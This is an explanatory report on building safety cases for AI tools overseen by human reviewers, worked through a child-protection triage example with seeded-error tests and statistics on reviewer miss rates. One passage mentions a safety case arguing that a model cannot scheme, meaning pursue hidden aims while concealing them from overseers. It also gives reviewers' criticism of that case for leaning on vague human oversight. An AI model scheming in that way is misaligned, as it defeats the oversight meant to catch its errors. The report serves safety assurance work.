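An agency that keeps its human reviewers still has to show how many of the AI's errors they stop, and it can do so in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 Windscale fire. Other British industries followed after other disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in 1988 and the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. Under this approach, a regulator sets a safety goal and the operator has to argue from evidence that it meets the goal, including evidence about any human reviewer it relies on.

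### A tool that ranks child-protection reports

Suppose a child-protection office receives 10,000 reports a year, and an AI tool ranks them by urgency. Staff visit the top 1,000 families the same day, while the other 9,000 wait up to ten days. An official reads each report alongside its ranking and can move it up or down. Two days later, a colleague calls someone who knows the child, such as a teacher, about each report in the slower queue.

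The hazard is that a child in immediate danger waits because the tool ranked the report too low and the official left it there. The top claim might be that, with the office's current staff, caseload and software, this happens to no more than one child a year on average. Someone with the authority to set that limit has to choose it and defend it, because calculation can't settle whether one child a year is acceptable.

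If 200 of the reports each year concern a child in immediate danger, the expected number of children who wait is:

200 × *e* × *m* × *r*

Here *e* is the share of dangerous reports that the tool ranks too low, *m* is the share of those that the official leaves in the slower queue, and *r* is the share of the reports left there that the telephone call misses. If the three values are 10%, 10% and 50%, the result is exactly one child a year. Each value is a sub-claim that needs its own evidence.

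| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool ranks no more than 10% of dangerous reports too low | Past reports, judged by specialists who have not seen the ranking |
| Officials leave no more than 10% of those in the slower queue | Seeded errors in normal work: invented reports of a child in danger that arrive with a low ranking |
| Calls fail to pick up no more than half of the rest | Rehearsed calls about seeded reports that got past an official |
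| Officials almost never lower a correct high ranking | Dangerous reports with correct rankings, mixed in with the seeded errors |

The last row covers a second way the same hazard can arise. The tool ranks 180 of the 200 dangerous reports correctly. If officials wrongly lower 1% of those, and the calls catch half of these mistakes, another 0.9 children a year would wait and the office would exceed its limit. The office might require a second signature before anyone lowers an urgent report's ranking.

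The office can multiply the three values only if it measures each one on the cases that reach that stage. It must measure *m* on reports the tool got wrong, read by officials who have seen the ranking. Measuring how well officials spot danger without a ranking isn't enough, because a low ranking may change how they read a report. Danger that both the tool and the official missed may also be hard for the colleague who makes the call to spot, so *r* could be much worse than the office's general experience of such calls suggests.

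### What "a human reviews it" leaves out

Many offices would fill the second row with a sentence such as "a trained official reviews every ranking". That describes a procedure, but *m* could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If officials miss 60% of the tool's errors, like the reviewer in the earlier 1,000-case example, six children a year wait instead of one. If they miss all the errors, ten children wait. An office that writes this sentence and then claims to meet its limit has assumed, without saying so, that *m* is 10%.

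The office could also produce a log of 9,000 low rankings that officials had confirmed with their signatures, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering, points out that a record that people accepted an item does not establish that the item is correct.

Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers object that the case relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what that oversight would consist of in practice. They also thought the comparison between AI systems and human employees was weak, partly because an AI can produce more output than people can realistically check and can repeat one mistake in many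 places at once.

The law article *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how policymakers end up in this position. It calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker worries that an algorithm can't do something, remembers that people can, and adds a person. But the combination doesn't simply have the strengths of both. In the child-protection office, the official may be good at noticing fear behind a neutral sentence and still miss it in a report marked as routine.

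The safety case can hold even when an honest measurement shows that officials miss many of the tool's errors. If they miss 60%, the office still meets its limit as long as the tool ranks no more than about 1.7% of dangerous reports too low. By measuring *m*, the office can find out whether it has to spend its money on the tool or the telephone calls.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If officials miss a share *p* of errors, and each error is an independent test, they catch all of *n* seeded errors with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Officials who miss 10% of errors would therefore catch all of 29 seeded errors only 4.7% of the time (0.9^29). So if an office's officials catch all 29, the office can reject a miss rate of 10% or more at 95% confidence.

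| Miss rate to reject | Seeded errors needed if officials miss none | If they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The bottom row applies to the claim about correct high rankings, for which even a 1% error rate was too high. Supporting that claim would take ten times as many test reports as supporting the one about missed errors.

Aerospace engineers have long tested human inspectors this way. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Forsyth, Suits and colleagues, 2023) states that inspections of parts whose cracking could be disastrous must be shown, with 95% confidence, to find 90% of flaws of a given size. The usual demonstration uses 29 flawed specimens, and NASA has separate guidance for inspectors who have fewer.

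Officials pass the 29-error test only if they catch every error, so those who miss 5% of errors would fail it 77% of the time, and those who miss 2% would fail it 44% of the time. An office that expects a few misses should plan a bigger test and fix the number of seeded errors in advance, because adding more after each miss until the total looks acceptable gives a false result more than 5% of the time.

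The calculation also assumes that each seeded error is an independent test, and this assumption is easy to break. Suppose half the officials in an office never miss an error and the other half miss 20%, so the average miss rate is 10%. If one official chosen at random handles all 29 seeded errors, the office gets a perfect score about half the time, because there is a 50% chance of choosing someone who never misses. If 29 different officials handle one each, it gets a perfect score 4.7% of the time, which is the figure the calculation gives. Repeating the same error also breaks independence, so ten seeded reports shown to three officials each do not count as 30 independent tests. AFGROW, a resource on metal fatigue, makes the equivalent point that several inspections of one crack give information about that crack but none about how inspections vary between cracks.

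The seeded errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones. Suppose half of the real errors are plain statements of danger that the tool overlooked, and half are dangers that appear only when someone compares the report with an earlier one. Officials might catch all of the first kind and miss 60% of the second. A test containing only the first kind would then show a miss rate of zero, when the true rate is 30%. The best source of seeded errors is therefore a collection of the tool's actual mistakes, with the names and details changed. This is difficult for a new tool because nobody has seen its mistakes yet.

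People also search differently when they are being tested. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12% of the same cancers.

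Unlike in their normal work, the radiologists in that session knew they were taking part in a study, and half of the images showed cancer. In North American screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Rarity probably explains a good part of the difference in miss rates, since laboratory experiments consistently find that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer (*The message matters* lists several). The child-protection officials have an even harder task, because only about two in every 1,000 reports they confirm are wrongly ranked. If their miss rate also grew two and a half times from test to office, a measured 10% would become 25%, and 2.5 children a year would wait.

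Evans and colleagues avoided most of this by adding cases so slowly that cancer remained rare. The office could do the same by spreading 29 seeded errors over a year. That would raise the number of wrong low rankings from 20 to 49, which is still only about five in every 1,000, but the office would have to wait a year for its answer.

### American defence guidance

The US military has gone further than most civilian agencies in writing down what to test. In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published four test frameworks, covering the model, human systems integration, systems integration and operations (CDAO 2024). The division is useful because a good result in one doesn't imply a good result in the others. In the child-protection office, a model test would estimate *e* and a human systems integration test would estimate *m*. A systems integration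 test might show that the case software cuts off the ranking's explanation after 200 characters, and an operational test would show what happens on a Monday morning when two people are off sick.

The framework for human systems integration lists 13 concepts for testers to consider. Someone testing a reviewer would care most about workload (how much attention and effort the job demands) and situation awareness (whether the person knows what is happening and what is likely to happen next). Calibrated trust also matters. Any of the three can fail separately. For example, an official may know exactly how often the tool is wrong but have no time to check its output.

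The framework also calls for linking behavioural, survey and interview data. Suppose a log shows that an official confirmed a seeded error in 40 seconds. The same official says in a survey that they did not feel rushed, and in an interview that the tool "checks the police database", which it doesn't. From the log alone, the office might have blamed workload and hired more staff. The linked data show that the cause was a false belief about the tool, which one paragraph of training could correct.

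Testers should also use representative users instead of "golden crews", hand-picked operators who know the system unusually well. A supplier prefers to demonstrate its product with its best people. If those operators miss 5% of the tool's errors and ordinary officials miss 30%, the same software goes from an expected one child waiting every two years to three every year.

Two later Department of Defense documents extended this guidance. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests, which check whether AI-enabled and autonomous systems work in realistic conditions. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which covers tests during development, names human systems integration, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. This is a practical reason to measure reviewers' performance early, because if a programme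 discovers only in its final trial that operators can't spot wrong labels, it may have to redesign the display, retrain everyone and repeat the trial.

Calibrated trust has proved difficult to measure. In 2023, the Pentagon's research office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). The university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* said at the time that there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. The centre was to develop those standards and ways of providing evidence for assurance.

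In April 2025, CaTE published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a researcher's log, the guidebook emphasises both the trustworthiness of the system and the trust of its operators. The centre's other main product is the Army research with 114 soldiers described earlier. Researchers spent a month alongside soldiers who were learning to use new drones and robots, and recorded them with audio recorders on the soldiers' uniforms and cameras clipped to the operators. In one exercise, they gave three groups of soldiers the same type of drone with different success rates, which is a sensible way to test whether trust follows performance.

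In 2025, Mezzacappa and colleagues were still processing the recordings and wrote that future funding would support a full interpretation. Their questionnaire had not yet produced a clear measure of trust. The centre's current status is unclear from public accounts published that year. A weapons programme that needs evidence about its operators now would do better to count how often they accept wrong labels than to wait for a trust score.

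### Drawing the boundary around the people

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases for software, think most AI developers look for danger in the wrong place. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, identify hazards, write safety requirements, check that they address the hazards, specify the system, verify that the software meets the specification, and assemble the assurance case.

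Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure to verify its software. They trace the failures to the earlier check on the requirements, as with the 737 Max, whose engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. They also warn against defining the system as the algorithm alone, without the people who use it. By that reasoning, the child-protection office could buy a tool that meets its specification and still hurt someone if nobody wrote a requirement for what officials should do with a low ranking.

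The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, developed at the University of York, has a place for that requirement. Habli and colleagues draw a safety case as a diagram in which each claim rests on more detailed claims below it. An ethical argument at the top covers who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. Below it, a system argument covers the setting, the staffing and the hazards, including over-reliance and under-reliance. The arguments at the bottom cover the models, with one pattern for single-purpose models and another for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

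For the ranking tool, the ethical argument would have to address the fact that the office saves time while children with ordinary-looking reports bear the risk. The system argument would contain *m* and *r*, and only *e* would belong to the model. The levels also affect each other. Habli and colleagues argue that a person who isn't free to disagree with the AI is a weaker control on risk, so a rule requiring officials to justify every change to a ranking would weaken the system argument even though the rule isn't part of the software.

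The worked example of a satellite that detects wildfires limits both missed fires and false alerts. The system must identify 95% of active fires in its images and raise no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. A reviewer also needs limits on both missed errors and false alarms. The diagrams also mark points where a claim depends on something that might be unreliable, and link each one to a separate argument for trusting it. In the child-protection case, the most important of these arguments would explain why the seeded errors resemble the real ones.

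Engineers seldom collect this kind of evidence, as York's own projects show. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 demonstration projects that a York programme had supported, in fields from farming to space. Only one used a method for understanding the wider work the AI would fit into. Its team, working on an AI tool for the Welsh ambulance service, observed and interviewed staff to map the people, tasks, tools and organisation around the tool. Another project, which predicted how drivers would take over from a self-driving car, called its framework "human-centred" because it involved users, but Preston and colleagues didn't think that was enough.

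York plans to develop a human-centred assurance framework but has not built it yet. Its work therefore gives a good account of where evidence about reviewers belongs in a safety case, but much less detail on how to produce that evidence.

### Keeping the case true after deployment

A value of *m* measured in March may not hold for the same office later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A new screen layout, a new manager or habituation after months of mostly correct rankings could therefore change *m* even if the model stays the same.

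In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) expect some of the assumptions in any safety case to fail once people use the system. They therefore propose that designers write down each assumption about users and the context in which it holds. The Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram help to find these assumptions. Both are used to assess how features of the design help people anticipate what the system will do, and control it, in a range of scenarios.

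The team then revises the assumptions both synchronously, updating the evidence in the safety case at planned points in the system's life, and asynchronously, when a signal suggests that an assumption no longer holds. The child-protection office might record the assumptions that its officials have eight minutes per report and know which databases the tool can't access. It could review both every six months, and reopen the safety case at once if the caseload rose by a fifth. The team needs to choose its signals carefully, because the obvious ones are all unreliable by themselves.

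Override rates are the easiest evidence to collect because the software already records them, but they don't show how many of the system's errors officials catch. Suppose the system ranks 9,000 reports low in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and officials move 100 of the 9,000 up. The override rate would be the same whether those 100 included 18 of the dangerous reports or only two. Checking the 100 would show how many changes were right, but not how many dangerous reports remained among the other 8,900. Even if officials had missed 18, a random sample of 500 from the 8,900 would contain only about one of them. An office where errors are rare therefore needs to insert known errors deliberately and measure how often officials catch them.

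Review times have a different weakness in that they are hard to interpret. If the median falls from eight minutes to four, officials may have become quicker with experience or stopped reading. A long time may mean that an official worked carefully or left the file open over lunch. If managers set a five-minute minimum, officials will keep each report open for five minutes whether or not they read it. It is more informative to compare the time officials spend on reports with seeded errors with the time they spend on other reports, and to record whether they open the child's earlier file.

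Seeded errors measure *m* directly, but slowly. The office plants 29 a year, or about seven per quarter. Suppose it investigates whenever officials miss three or more of the seven. If their true miss rate is 10%, this rule will cause a false alarm in fewer than 3% of quarters. But if the miss rate has risen to 30%, the rule will detect the change in only 35% of quarters, so the office would take almost nine months on average to find out. During that time, children would be waiting at three times the rate the safety case allows. Officials may also learn to recognise planted reports, or warn each other about them, which would improve the results without changing the real miss rate.

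A falling override rate, shorter reviews and fewer visits to earlier files are weak evidence on their own. If all three appear in the same month, the office is justified in planting a larger batch of errors immediately instead of waiting for the next quarter.

But a single office can't detect every problem. If 100 offices use the same tool and each accepts one missed child a year, a faulty update could produce dozens of cases across the country in a week, and each office might blame its own case on bad luck. Someone has to monitor all the offices together. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has taken on part of that job. Its paper *Navigating the uncharted* lists "critical overreliance" as one of four priorities for the institute's Societal Resilience team, and defines it as overdependence on AI for critical decisions, such as managing energy grids or telecommunications, which could lead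 to accidents or widespread failures.

The institute plans to map where people use advanced AI, including uses that employers haven't approved, and to run experiments on how people behave with it in realistic settings. It also wants to build monitoring systems and test possible remedies, and it pays for outside research through its Challenge Fund. None of this yet gives an agency a figure for its safety case. The institute's definition concerns dependence across a whole sector, so its work may miss an official who confirms rankings too quickly unless the experiments include ordinary casework.

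### Cost, gaming and false precision

The basic test adds only about 5% to the hours spent on ordinary reviews, though a small agency may say it can't afford any of this. If each seeded report takes two hours to write and eight minutes to read, 29 of them take about 62 hours, compared with about 1,333 hours a year for the officials' ordinary reviews. The tool decides which children wait, so an agency that finds the test too expensive should ask whether the reviews themselves are worth paying for.

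The cost rises steeply if the office has to test every official separately. NASA had the same problem with its inspectors, and says it therefore publishes standard flaw sizes that most qualified inspectors can find. Inspectors who work within those sizes don't have to demonstrate their ability individually. Agencies that share a tool could similarly pool their results, although caseworkers probably differ more than inspectors who have passed the same qualification. It is also reasonable to demand less evidence when less is at stake. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* describes how the rules for airborne software set the level of qualification a tool needs according to the harm its errors could cause.

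Gaming is harder to prevent. An agency that writes its own seeded errors has an incentive to make them easy to spot, and a supplier that sees them can adjust the product to highlight those errors. Another body could write the errors and keep them secret until after the test, as examination boards do. That body would need access to the tool's real mistakes, which neither the agency nor the supplier will want to share.

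The objection about false precision is stronger. "One child a year" is the product of three uncertain figures, though it looks like a measurement. If each figure has a 5% chance of being worse than its stated limit, the chance that at least one is worse could be as high as 15%. The formula also leaves out any route to harm that nobody thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute most modern aircraft failures to such omissions. Habli and colleagues concede that a safety case can degenerate into a paper exercise, and cite the review that followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

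Still, an agency that promises "robust human oversight" instead of giving a figure faces the same uncertainty, and nobody can check its claim. If the office gives a figure of one child and four wait, everyone can see that something in the argument was wrong and look for the error.

The most serious difficulty is that a system can change before a trial of it is finished. A supplier may update its model every few weeks, while the office needs a year to plant 29 errors at a natural rate. The office can re-estimate *e* in a day by running old reports through the new version, but its estimate of *m* may no longer hold, because the new version's mistakes may be harder to see. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly objected that tests of a model are evidence about one moment, and that a developer also has to give assurance about its processes and organisation.

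After each update, a cautious office could assume that its officials catch none of the tool's mistakes until a new test shows otherwise. With *m* at 100%, the office would meet its limit only if the tool ranked no more than 1% of dangerous reports too low. To show this, the office would need to test the tool on 299 dangerous reports and find that it ranked none of them too low. It could collect that many from about 18 months of its own records. If the new version fails this test, the office can keep using the old one until it has tested its officials with the new one. Suppliers may withdraw old versions at short notice, so the contract should give the office the right to keep using one.

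### Whether such cases predict what happens

Critics point out that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and Habli and colleagues accept that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Nobody has yet shown that a safety case built on evidence about reviewers predicts how many errors those reviewers will miss at work. The mammography study gives a specific reason to doubt that it would, because a test session would have made the radiologists look much better than they were.

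Finding out whether these limits are reliable would take a group of agencies, perhaps 40, that each publish an upper limit for *m* at 95% confidence before deployment. A year later, independent experts would establish how many of the tool's real errors the officials had missed. If the tests were sound, about two of the 40 agencies at most should turn out worse than their limit. If 15 did, the tests had overstated how well officials catch errors, and regulators would know to discount such figures or demand different tests. Even then, if the agencies with the lowest published limits really did miss the fewest errors, a regulator could still use the safety cases to decide where to look first.

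The experts would have to count real errors, because comparing one set of seeded errors with another would show only that one seeded test predicts another. At 20 real errors per office each year, 40 offices would produce about 800 a year. To find the ones that officials missed, the experts would have to follow up the children in the slower queue. Hospital admissions for injuries, which Grimon and Mills used in their trial, would be a good place to start.
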